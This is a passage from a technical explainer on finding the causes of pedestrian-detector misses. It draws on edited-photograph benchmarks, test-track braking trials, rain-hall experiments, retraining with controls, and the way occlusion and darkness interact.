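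| Shrink the person | cut out, fill the hole, paste back at 99% of the size |
| Paste an occluder | paste the same object beside the person, covering nothing |
| Darken the image | run the same conversion with the brightness unchanged |
| Change the background | cut out the person and paste them back into their own photograph |
| Repaint the clothes | repaint them from a description of the clothes already there |

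Suppose a detector misses 10% of 500 pedestrians in the original photographs, 14% after the sham edit and 30% after shrinking. Of the 20-point increase, 4 points come from cutting and pasting and 16 from small size. To measure the effect of size, the engineer can compare the sham and real edits of each person in pairs, as with two renderings of a simulated scene.

A sham edit can understate the damage done by editing. When the software pastes a woman back into her own photograph, the strip of old background around her outline matches its surroundings, so the seam almost disappears. On a new street, the same strip may leave a visible halo. The engineer can check for this by moving her into another photograph of the same street, or by repeating the experiment with several ways of blending the edges.

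### ContextShift: one edited object per photograph

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar applied such edits to 4,952 COCO photographs for *ContextShift*, a benchmark published in June 2026. They made 131,885 images, not counting those with natural backgrounds, which they inserted during testing. Some edits shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved one object and filled the hole with LaMa, a neural network for removing objects. Others replaced the whole background with a plain colour, a gradient, blurry noise or a photograph of another place. They ran five detectors on the images: Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR, D-FINE and YOLO26M.

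The benchmark has two evaluation modes. In manipulated-object mode, the program scores only the object that the edit changed, while full-image mode includes every labelled object in the picture. These are the changes in misses per image, averaged over the five detectors:

| Edit | Edited object only | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | +106.2% | +21.7% |
| Rotating | +93.5% | +8.3% |
| Moving | +16.4% | +3.7% |
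| Enlarging | −8.5% | +0.4% |

Full-image mode dilutes the effect because most objects in a photograph are unchanged, so a study of causes needs manipulated-object mode. Full-image mode is still useful for finding side effects, such as a pasted van that makes the detector miss a cyclist behind it.

The study compares every edit with the untouched photograph and has no sham edit. Moving an object comes closest to one, because it involves the same cutting, filling and pasting as shrinking but keeps the object's size. The 16.4% for moving also includes any harm from the new position, so processing seems to explain only a small part of the 106.2% for shrinking. This comparison is loose, because the team could move objects in only 1,355 photographs but shrank one in all 4,952, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

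Replacing the background with a photograph of another place had the largest effect. In pictures with a single object, misses rose by 90% for Deformable DETR and by 227% for Faster R-CNN, with the other three detectors in between. These increases are relative, so a rise of 227% could mean going from 2% to 6.5% or from 20% to 65%. When Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the swap on photographs with several objects, misses of the edited object rose by only 24% to 72%. This may be partly because detectors already miss more objects in crowded pictures, so the same number of extra misses is a smaller percentage increase.

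The team also graded how well each new background suited the object. The grade compares how often a kind of object o appears in a kind of place p with how often it would appear there by chance:

log[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log P(o, p).

The score for how well a background suits an object runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. A pizza in a pizzeria scores 0.87 and a pizza in a Zen garden −0.18. The share of objects that received a box in roughly the right place, at any confidence, fell by 22.5% for the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, 3.6% for the middle fifth and 9.9% for the most suitable fifth.

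These grades partly make up for the missing sham edit. All the images went through the same pasting, so pasting alone cannot explain why unsuitable backgrounds did much more harm than middling ones. Lighting could explain it, if unsuitable places also tend to be lit differently. Zlotnikov and colleagues suspect that pasted objects do badly in the most suitable places because they don't match the lighting, scale or position that a detector has learned to associate with those places. If so, the edit changed more than the background.

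The pattern stayed the same when the blending varied from crude cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing, although its size changed. A second check used 36,335 objects in unedited photographs, sorted by how well each suited its scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least suitable fifth than in the middle fifth. Editing damage cannot affect that comparison, but object size and distance can, because they were not held fixed.

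The default pasting method also changes the object it pastes. It trims one pixel all round, so an arm four pixels wide loses half its width. It also softens the edge, shifts the brightness by up to 15% and blurs the object slightly. These changes hardly matter for large objects, but a pedestrian benchmark contains many people small enough to have arms that thin. The results for swapped backgrounds pool 30 kinds of object, including people, so they don't measure how much an unfamiliar street raises the miss rate for pedestrians.

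### Occlusion in steps of ten per cent

Edited photographs are more necessary for studying occlusion than for most attributes, because recorded data rarely contain enough people at every level of occlusion. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) report in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* that KITTI has 1,669 pedestrians labelled fully visible, 236 partly occluded and 208 "difficult to see". Detection performance drops from each group to the next, but they point out that size, distance and lighting also vary.

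Gilroy and colleagues therefore assembled 724 images showing 820 pedestrians, with at least 55 people in each of ten bands from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden. Some of the occlusion was natural, and some came from objects they pasted over fully visible people. To measure how much of each person was hidden, they used one network to locate body parts such as elbows and knees, and another, Mask R-CNN, to outline the person. Their program then added up the visible parts with a method adapted from the rule doctors use to estimate how much skin a burn covers. They checked difficult cases with very high occlusion by hand.

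The experiment used seven detectors designed between 2015 and 2019, all trained on COCO. The score is average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Score over all levels |
|---|---|
| CenterNet | 0.533 |
| SSDlite | 0.464 |
| SSD | 0.412 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.411 |
| R-FCN | 0.411 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.398 |
| RetinaNet | 0.361 |

Scores fell as occlusion increased. The number of people found generally began to drop sharply once more than half the body was hidden, though for RetinaNet the drop began at 30%. CenterNet scored best up to 80% occlusion, and Mask R-CNN scored best above that.

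The two SSD detectors found the most people at high occlusion, but they returned roughly 100 times as many false boxes as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. For one occluded pedestrian, SSD produced 84 boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of about 20%, so a threshold of 0.5 would make SSD miss that person. Faster R-CNN produced four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 88%.

The test controls occlusion better than KITTI does, but it doesn't compare the same person at different levels. The images come from street datasets and from collections made for recognising the same person in several photographs. If one source supplied more of the heavily occluded people, the source would be a confounder. The pasted occluders could have been used to show each person in all ten bands, which would have been a better design. Mask R-CNN also helped label the occlusion and was one of the detectors tested,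 so its labelling errors and its misses may be related. The occlusion percentage also doesn't record which body part is hidden.

The scores are for older detectors, but occlusion remains a problem for newer ones, including the version of YOLOv8 that Onyenweaku and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Reflective clothing on a dark test track

Some attributes are hard to edit convincingly in photographs. Retroreflective material, for example, sends light back towards its source, so its brightness depends on the headlights and the camera's position. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested it physically for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars for safety.

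Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The crossing was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the 20 lux that the US highway authority recommends. They tested every combination with low beams, a factorial design, and also tested the black clothes on the unlit road with high beams.

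The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one. The other two cars hit the mannequin in 84% (Honda) and 88% (Mazda) of their runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low beams:

| Car | Light at the crossing | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
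| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda didn't slow for any outfit on the unlit road, so a test run only there would have found no effect of clothing. At 10 lux, it did 86 points better with white clothes than with black. The Mazda did 8 points better with white than with black on the unlit road, but 52 points worse at 20 lux. The effect of white clothing therefore depends on both the light and the car.

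Each figure in the table comes from about four runs, so one run without braking can move an average by 25 points. The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% may be only this kind of variation. The evidence on the strips is stronger. Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition after two runs in a row with almost no reduction in speed, so each car had at least two runs from each side of the road at each lighting level, or 12 in total. If the Mazda braked for strips half the time, the chance of it failing in all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000.

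Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' systems registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a human shape. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the strips changed the mannequin's brightness as well as its pattern. Covering the same area with a single block of reflective material would separate the two effects.

### Whether the car brakes and whether the detector sees

These tests measure the whole vehicle, including the headlights, the camera, the detector, a program that tracks objects from frame to frame, a rule for when to brake and, in two of the three cars, radar. With the mannequin in black and no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the speed reduction from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda, without any change to their detectors. Because headlights affect the results, IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test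 of pedestrian autobrake* limits the ratings of camera-based systems to cars with the headlights used in the test.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a follow-up by the American motoring organisation AAA, shows how much braking and detection can differ. It tested four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, with five runs per condition. By day, a Tesla Model 3 warned its driver about a mannequin in ordinary clothes in all five runs, from about 25 m away, but never applied the emergency brakes. It avoided a collision in three runs only because the driver released the accelerator and the electric motor slowed the car. In the other two it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h. The car therefore failed two runs if failure means a collision, five if it means no emergency braking, and none if it means no warning. Of these three measures, the warning is the closest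 to detection.

AAA also dressed the mannequin in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, as road workers wear. By day this did no harm. At night, on an unlit road with low beams, the number of collisions avoided out of five changed as follows:

| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
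| Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

The Accord warned its driver in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes and in none of the five with the other outfit. If clothing made no difference, the three warnings would all fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance about one time in 12, so the result alone is weak evidence. It is more believable because another Honda did not respond to a pedestrian in reflective clothing in the IIHS test. However, AAA finished the runs with ordinary clothes before starting the others, so anything that changed during the evening, such as dew on the windscreen, could also explain the difference. Alternating the outfits would have avoided this problem.

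If an engineer can record the car's camera images during such runs, she can run the detector on them separately and count misses frame by frame. She still has to allow for the detector responding differently to a mannequin than to a person. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design systems narrowly around them, in which case a car could brake more reliably for the mannequin than for people.

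### Rain indoors

The CARISSMA test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, has nozzles that produce rain over a length of 50 m, so researchers can film the same scene with and without rain, which they can't control outdoors. Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019), in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*, placed a standard dummy car 10 m from a camera there and recorded it dry and then in rain of 100 mm per hour. That is about 30 times the heaviest rain in the nuScenes test images, in which Kuznietsov and colleagues found that weather had little influence.

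The camera program combined a simple detector, trained on 233 pictures of cars, with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. In the rain, its score for the dummy fell from 0.89 to 0.70, and the box shifted by 13 pixels and grew by 6%. The lower score would cause a miss only if the threshold were between those two values. The total strength of the edges in the car's part of the image fell by 49%, which suggests that rain does harm partly by reducing contrast. At 30 m the program also failed in dry conditions, so the tests at that distance could not show any effect of rain.

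The experiment is a good example of how to hold a scene fixed, but its numbers are for an outdated detector and a car, not a pedestrian. The sensors stood outside the rain because some were not waterproof, so the result leaves out the effect of drops on the windscreen, which may matter as much as the rain in the air. The result does include the effect of the wet floor, which reflected a faint image of the car.

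### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | high to set up, then very low per image | rendered people and light | everything in the scene description |
| Edited photographs | low; more than 100,000 images in ContextShift | real people and streets, artificial seams | everything except the traces of editing |
| Test track | high; 167 runs for IIHS, at least 80 for AAA | real light, sensors and car, but a mannequin | clothes, speed, path and lamps, but not the sky |
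| Indoor rain hall | high, and few such halls exist | real water and cameras, artificial surroundings | weather and light, within the length of the hall |

Because track runs are scarce, it makes sense to screen many attributes with edited photographs and reserve the track for the few that seem to cause the most misses. The engineer can also use the track to test the edits. She films the mannequin in a black coat and then in a reflective vest, edits the vest onto the first recording, and runs the detector on all three versions. If the detector finds the mannequin in the real vest but misses it in the edited one, the edit caused the miss, and she should not trust the same edit on photographs of real pedestrians.

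## Telling pedestrians that are hard to see from those the detector has not learned

Changing one attribute in a photograph or on a test track can show that the attribute causes misses, but not why. A man who is 15 pixels tall in a noisy night image may be too hard to see. If the detector misses a child kneeling in daylight 10 m from the car, its training set probably contained too few kneeling children. More training images may help the detector find the child, but probably not the man.

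People who are hard to see also tend to be rare in training data, so counting how often an attribute value occurs in the training set can't show which of the two causes a miss. Bayzidi and colleagues excluded any factor whose recall followed how often its values occurred, but that rule would also exclude a factor that is rare and also makes people harder to detect in itself. The boundary between the two causes also shifts with training, because a detector trained on thousands of 30-pixel figures can probably find people from faint cues that a detector trained on large figures never learned to use.

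### Predicting detection from visibility alone

Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, separate the two causes with a second program, which predicts whether a pedestrian is detectable from measurements of visibility. They use simulated streets, where the renderer supplies exact values for ten factors:

- the width and height of the person's box and the position of its centre (four factors),
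- the distance from the camera and the number of visible pixels,
- the share of the body that is hidden,
- three measures of contrast, each of which compares the person's average colour with that of the surroundings: for the whole body, for 12 separate body segments, and for a 5-pixel strip along the outline.

The list leaves out age, ethnicity, pose and type of clothing, which can affect the prediction only by changing one of the ten measurements. The method has six steps:

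1. Train a reference detector on simulated streets. Hagn and Grau used Cascade R-CNN.
2. Run it on other simulated pedestrians (17,012 in their experiment) and record which ones it finds.
3. Train a small neural network to predict that result from the ten factors.
4. Run the detector under test on a further set of simulated pedestrians (26,745).
5. Select the pedestrians whom the network classifies as detectable but the detector under test misses.
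6. Look up which 3D figure each of them was, and keep the figures selected in more than 10% of their appearances.

The reference detector learned from rendered people, so its misses should mostly reflect poor visibility. If it usually finds people of a given size, occlusion and contrast, but the tested detector misses one of them, the tested detector's training data is a more likely cause than poor visibility.

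The network reached an F1 score of 0.93, which is hard to judge without knowing what share of the pedestrians the reference detector found. If the detector found 87% of them, a program that always answered "detectable" would also score 0.93.

Even a fairly accurate network lets many hard-to-see people into the selection, because the detector under test misses them too. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians are too hard to see, and the detector misses all of them. It also misses 180 of the other 9,000 because of gaps in its training. If the network misclassifies 10% of each group, the selection contains 162 people the detector hasn't learned and 100 who are hard to see, so more than a third of it is wrong. The 10% rule in the last step reduces this problem, since random errors should be spread over all the figures instead of being concentrated in a few.

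The ten factors also show what made people hard to see. Hagn and Grau sorted the pedestrians into bins by each factor and calculated the rank correlation with the reference detector's miss rate. The correlation was 0.995 for distance, −0.995 for visible pixels, 0.993 for occlusion and −0.953 for whole-body contrast, but only −0.343 for contrast along the outline. These are rank correlations for one factor at a time, so they don't measure the size of each effect or separate it from the effects of the other factors.

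### Which people the detectors had not learned

Hagn and Grau tested two copies of Cascade R-CNN, one trained on CityPersons and one on EuroCity Persons. Of about 150 human figures in the simulation, the method picked out 23 for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity Persons detector. Both detectors often missed a man in traditional Arab clothing, as well as people sitting or kneeling, especially children. They also missed a standing woman waving and another with a luggage trolley. The CityPersons detector had more trouble with people from outside Europe and with unusual standing poses, and the EuroCity Persons detector had slightly more trouble with sitting and kneeling children.

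The effects of ethnicity and location in these findings can't be separated from the effect of clothing. Hagn and Grau noticed that the CityPersons detector did worst when people wore clothes typical of their region but uncommon in Europe. The Arab man's robe, skin colour and region of origin appear together in one figure, so any of them could explain the misses. Dressing the same figure in jeans and a jacket, and a European figure in the robe, would separate the effect of clothing from those of skin colour and region.

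The two detectors may also have missed some figures because the figures looked artificial. Both learned from photographs, while the reference detector learned from rendered images. If artificial appearance were the whole explanation, we would expect the two detectors to have trouble with most of the 150 figures. It could still explain a few that the simulator renders badly, and we could identify those by testing the detectors on photographs of real people in the same poses and clothes.

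To find out whether unfamiliar poses were responsible, Hagn and Grau looked for boxes that overlapped the true box by more than 0.25 but less than the 0.5 needed for a match. Such a box means the detector responded to the person but got the extent of the body wrong. They found six such pedestrians for each detector, four of which were the same. For the woman with the trolley, the true box included the trolley, but the CityPersons detector had drawn a tight box around the woman alone. The labelling rule caused that miss, so more training images of trolleys labelled in the usual way would not remove it.

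Hagn and Grau also mention a cause in the detector's design. Many detectors start from a fixed set of box shapes, called anchors, and adjust them to fit each person. If no anchor is wide enough for somebody sitting with outstretched legs, the detector may miss that person no matter how many similar examples it has trained on.

An engineer can get a rougher answer without a reference detector by testing only people who are obviously visible. Hagn describes an experiment on 2,640 rendered images that counted only people who were less than 25% hidden and whose boxes were wider than a tenth of the image's width and taller than a tenth of its height. SSD, a 2016 detector design, missed six human figures at least once and never found a doctor in white hospital clothes. Fixed limits are easy to explain, but these ignore contrast, so the doctor may have been hard to see against a pale background.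 They also exclude people who appear too small because they are far away.

The classifier only suggests that the training data have a gap. Counting examples, such as the kneeling children in CityPersons, checks this directly. Hagn did something similar for visibility when comparing a synthetic training set with CityPersons. He reduced each person's measurements to two numbers, plotted the synthetic people as points and drew an outline around them. Real people outside the outline had a combination of size, occlusion and contrast that the synthetic set lacked. As he added new scenes, the number of people outside fell from 70 to 35 at one setting of the outline. His method finds missing combinations but not rare ones, and it doesn't cover pose or clothing.

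### Giving more weight to people who are hard to see

In companion work from 2022, Hagn and Grau used the same factors to change how a detector trains. They first ran a detector on synthetic images and kept only the pedestrians it missed. For every pedestrian in CityPersons, they then calculated the distance d between that person's factors and the average factors of the missed group, using a measure (the Mahalanobis distance) that allows for the spread of each factor and the correlations among them. The person's weight in training is

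weight = 1 / (1 + d).

A pedestrian who matches the average missed pedestrian gets a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 4 from that average gets 0.2, so errors on the first count five times as much. The rule also lowers the weight of people who are much harder to see than the average missed pedestrian. This may be an advantage, because the detector can learn little from an image in which almost none of the person is visible.

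According to Hagn, the method improved on the best published result for the CityPersons benchmark. The benchmark averages the miss rate over nine confidence thresholds, which allow from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image. Most of the gain came from a large reduction in false positives, and the detector found only slightly more people. Fewer false positives still help with misses, because the engineer can lower the confidence threshold without ending up with more false alarms than before. But weighting can't supply missing examples, so if CityPersons contains no kneeling children, the method can't give them extra weight.

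### Retraining as an experiment

To test the diagnosis, the engineer can change the training data for one attribute, keep everything else the same, retrain the detector and measure its performance on the slice again. Developers already do roughly this. *VibE* (2025), based on interviews with developers of vision systems, reports that they typically pick a suspected cause, adjust the data, the model or the metrics, and check whether performance improves. Changing the training data is an intervention, like moving a pedestrian in a simulator, but it acts on what the detector has learned.

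The experiment also works in reverse, by removing examples from the training data. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) describes this for a program that recognises emergency road vehicles. A model trained without tow trucks recognised none of the tow trucks in a special test set, whereas a model trained on the complete data recognised some. Another model, trained without hazy images, got 6 of 15 hazy images right. With so few images, its true success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 68%. It did much better in light haze than in heavy haze, whereas the model trained on the complete data did well on both, so the heavily hazy images contained enough information to recognise the vehicles.

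If a retrained detector finds people in images where the old one missed them, those images contained enough information to detect them. If it still misses them, that is much weaker evidence that the information is lacking, because the engineer may have added too few training images, trained too briefly or used too small a network. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) lists other reasons a group's errors may persist after modest retraining. The group's labels may be noisier, the analysis may omit a relevant variable, or the network may have merged distinctions that matter for the group.

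### A thousand children and fifty failures

The retraining results of Bennaceur and colleagues illustrate both outcomes. After simulated tests showed that the small version of YOLOv5 failed on children, they tried several remedies, two of which used fine-tuning (continuing to train an already trained network on new data).

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of YOLOv5 | average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distance remained |
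| Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled child instances | collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in nominal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 50 labelled examples of failures | confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

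The result with 1,000 instances shows that the children were not too small to detect, though an engineer who had tried only the 50 examples might have concluded that they were. The result for gentle braking, which needed no retraining, supports this. For the car to start braking, the detector must have returned boxes for most of the children with at least 30% confidence, so it was already responding to them, but too weakly.

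Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 ms per image. At 50 km/h a car travels only about 2 cm in the additional 1.6 ms, so the delay alone probably doesn't explain the late braking.

The success with 1,000 instances does not prove that a shortage of children caused the failures, because the new images also differed from the original training data in other ways. The detector had trained on COCO's photographs, and the new images came from CARLA-BSP, a dataset made with the simulator used for the tests. The detector may have learned what CARLA's streets and figures look like. Fine-tuning on 1,000 CARLA adults would have tested this. If that had also eliminated collisions with children, it would have suggested that the original data lacked rendered people in general rather than children in particular.

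The fog result supports the same conclusion, because a shortage of children does not explain failures in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues say they chose CARLA-BSP to cover both child pedestrians and poor visibility, so the added images may have supplied both. The sets of 1,000 and 50 examples also came from different sources, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of examples.

The variety of the added people also matters. CARLA has only a few child figures, so the test probably used some that the detector had just trained on. Training on many images of the same few children may teach a detector to recognise only those children. Hagn trained segmentation networks on two synthetic datasets and tested them on real photographs. The dataset with fewer images but more varied scenes and figures gave better results, and he concluded that producing more images with the same figures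 isn't a viable strategy.

### Controls

The first thing to rule out is that any additional images would have helped. The engineer should therefore train another copy of the detector with the same number of images chosen at random. An invented example uses a detector that misses 30% of children, with every added image taken from the same recordings:

| Added to the training set | Children missed | Adults missed |
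|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 12% |
| 1,000 random pedestrians | 26% | 10% |
| 1,000 children | 18% | 11% |
| 1,000 adults as small in the image as the children | 20% | 8% |

Adding images of children to the training set lowers the miss rate on children by 12 points, but 4 of those points come from having more images of any kind. Adding images of small adults instead achieves 6 of the remaining 8 points. The training set therefore mainly lacked small figures, and collecting images of small adults, who are easier to find in recordings than children, would fix most of the shortage.

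*Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) compares training a pig detector on images chosen for being challenging with training it on random ones. With 400 training images, average precision was 97.16% for the challenging images and 95.92% for the random ones. Even 1,000 random images gave only 96.94%. Beyond 1,400 random images, adding more random ones made almost no difference, but adding challenging ones still raised performance. A plateau in performance therefore doesn't show that the objects still missed are too hard to see. The experiment doesn't show which attribute mattered, because the images were chosen for being difficult in general.

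The random images have to come from the same source as the targeted ones. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used generated images to find the kinds of scene where detectors miss vehicles seen from above. They tested three detectors, each trained separately on three datasets. City scenes were a weakness in all nine cases and industrial scenes in seven. Adding about 2,000 real images for each weak kind of scene raised average precision by 0.9 to 13.4 percentage points.

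For one of the three datasets, Panev and colleagues also added equal numbers of random images, which made two of the three detectors worse in most kinds of scene. But the random images came from another aerial dataset and from COCO's everyday photographs, so the comparison mixes the kind of scene with the source of the images. The COCO pictures were a particularly weak control. The separate results for each kind of scene are better evidence. In most cases, detection improved most in the kinds of scene that the team had added, which a general benefit from extra images would not explain.

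The engineer also has to train several detectors for each condition, each with a different random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the images, so two runs on identical data can give different detectors. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a suitable design from medical imaging. The experiment mislabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the correct ones, and tested whether the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would produce. The wrong labels did no significant harm when the group was hard to tell apart from other patients in the images, because the networks could learn the correct pattern from the other patients. The harm grew as the groups became easier to tell apart.

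In the invented example, suppose the miss rate for children varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two conditions then has a margin of error of about 5.5 points with one run per condition and about 3 points with five. Five runs are enough to confirm the 8-point gain over random images, but the 2-point difference between adding children and adding small adults could still be chance. Measuring that difference to within 1 point would take about 30 runs per condition.

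Other slices need measuring too, since a detector can improve on children at the expense of other groups. In the table, the detector trained with additional children misses 11% of adults, compared with 10% for the one trained with random images. That difference is too small to matter here, but a similar loss on cyclists or people in the dark might matter. Bennaceur and colleagues report the effect of fine-tuning on children and in fog, but give no separate result for adults.

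Retraining can also raise the confidence scores for everything, including bins and signposts. At an unchanged threshold, the detector would then miss fewer children without being better at recognising them, and a collision rate would not measure the additional false alarms. The engineer should set each detector's threshold so that all produce the same number of false positives per image before comparing their miss rates.

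## When no single attribute is the cause

The methods described so far estimate the effect of one attribute, but an engineer who applies them well may still find that no single attribute caused the misses. Darkness may cause a miss only when the pedestrian is also occluded, and "occlusion" covers several different problems. An effect averaged over thousands of pedestrians also may not apply to a particular pedestrian the detector missed.

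### Misses with two causes

Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 misses a woman and a man, each half hidden behind a parked van at night. An engineer rebuilds both scenes in a simulator and renders each four times. For both people, darkness lowers the detector's confidence by 0.25, and so does the van.

| Render | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Day, fully visible | 0.90, found | 0.70, found |
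| Night, fully visible | 0.65, found | 0.45, missed |
| Day, half hidden | 0.65, found | 0.45, missed |
| Night, half hidden | 0.40, missed | 0.20, missed |

The detector misses the woman only when darkness and occlusion coincide, so either a street lamp or a parking ban would prevent the miss. It misses the man if either is present, so he needs both. The two attributes lower the detector's confidence by the same amount for both people, but its confidence in the man starts lower, perhaps because of his dull coat. If the threshold were 0.7, either attribute alone would make the detector miss the woman too.

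Shapley values, which average what each attribute adds over every order of inclusion, cannot tell these cases apart. If a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, darkness receives

- woman: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½,
- man: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½,

and occlusion receives the other half each time. No other split is possible under two of the axioms that define the Shapley value, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists. The shares must add up to the whole change in the output, and interchangeable attributes must receive equal shares.

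*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the interaction as the joint effect minus the separate effects. The interaction distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the woman and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the man.

Changing one attribute at a time can fail to reveal either pattern, just as it failed to reveal the harm of a dark coat at night in the earlier simulation. If the engineer starts with the woman fully visible by day, neither change alone causes a miss. If the engineer starts with the man half hidden at night, neither change alone prevents one.

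Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what to call the cause in such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers a forest that burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needs both, all three versions of his definition call each one a cause. If either is enough, the two older versions still call each one a cause, but the 2015 version recognises only the pair. *What caused what?* (2017) proposes almost the opposite. It names the pair when both are needed, and one or the other, without deciding which, when either is enough. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one. The four renders show which changes would have prevented the miss, so an engineer who reports them avoids the dispute.

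### Interaction depends on the scale

In the table of renders, the two harms add up exactly when measured in confidence, but interact when measured in misses. The same thing happens with miss rates. In the invented test set of 10,000 people, darkness raises the miss rate from 5% to 7% for tall figures and from 40% to 42% for short ones. If we take the two size groups at face value, the effect of darkness looks like this:

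| Measure of the effect of darkness | Tall figures | Short figures |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in miss rate | 2 points | 2 points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| Odds ratio | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| Ratio of detection rates | 0.979 | 0.967 |

All four rows come from the same four miss rates, but whether darkness and size interact depends on the measure. The difference in miss rates shows no interaction. The miss-rate ratio and the odds ratio show darkness doing more harm to tall figures, which is why the fitted regression had an interaction term. The ratio of detection rates shows it doing slightly more harm to short ones.

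If two attributes both affect the miss rate, their effects cannot both add in percentage points and multiply, so "no interaction" means different things on different scales. For example, if the odds ratio for darkness were 1.43 in both groups, darkness would raise the miss rate for short figures by almost 9 points, to 48.8%, instead of by 2.

Some interactions appear on every scale. In the simulated example with coats, a dark coat had no effect by day and added 41 points at night. An effect of zero stays zero on any scale, so rescaling cannot remove this interaction. Rescaling also cannot remove an interaction in which an attribute helps in one condition and harms in another.

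The right scale depends on the engineer's decision. If she wants to know how many misses better lighting would prevent, she needs the difference in miss rates. On a street with 1,000 tall and 1,000 short figures at night, daylight would prevent 20 misses in each group. If she wants to know what share of the night misses would disappear, she needs that difference divided by the night miss rate. The result is 29% for tall figures (2 of 7 points) and 5% for short ones (2 of 42).

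### One name for several problems

*Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024) distinguishes pedestrians behind other pedestrians from those behind objects. It also notes that benchmarks vary a lot in how they define occlusion and grade its severity. A high miss rate for "occluded" people may therefore have several causes.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a dataset that marks 17 points on each person, such as the left knee and the nose, as visible or hidden. For each point, they calculated the difference in miss rate between people with the point hidden and people with it visible. Averaged over their eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the difference was 21.1 percentage points for the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. They suggest that a typical case is a person behind a car, with only the head and upper body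 showing.

These numbers don't measure how much covering each body part lowers detection, because a point counts as hidden whether a car, another pedestrian or the person's own body covers it. Each eye is hidden in about half of the people, and 30% of the people face away from the camera. If those who face away account for 60% of the hidden eyes and facing away has no effect on detection, the gap of about 4 points for eyes implies a gap of 10 points for eyes hidden by something else. The true gap may be larger, because the detectors found people seen from behind slightly more often than people seen from the front.

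Khoshkdahan and colleagues also compared each body point separately, but a bonnet that covers the ankles often covers the knees too. The 21.1-point difference probably comes from hiding much of the lower body, not just a single joint.

The gap also depends on the detector. For hidden knees it was about 7 points for Cascade R-CNN and 34 for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector from 2025. Further training on CityPersons reduced the left-ankle gap of the smaller YOLOv12-S from 32.7 to 20.9 points, although its overall miss rate at that threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Hidden legs therefore cause misses partly because of what a detector has learned.

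Feifel and colleagues sorted occluded pedestrians by what hid them, using CityPersons images in which annotators had labelled every pixel. Their program picks out boxes in which the pedestrian's own pixels fill less than 60% of the area. It then measures how much of the box belongs to scenery, such as cars, plants and traffic signs, and how much to other people. This gave 364 pedestrians behind scenery, 438 behind other people and 130 ambiguous cases. The scenery group still mixes causes, because it includes people cut off by the edge of the picture.

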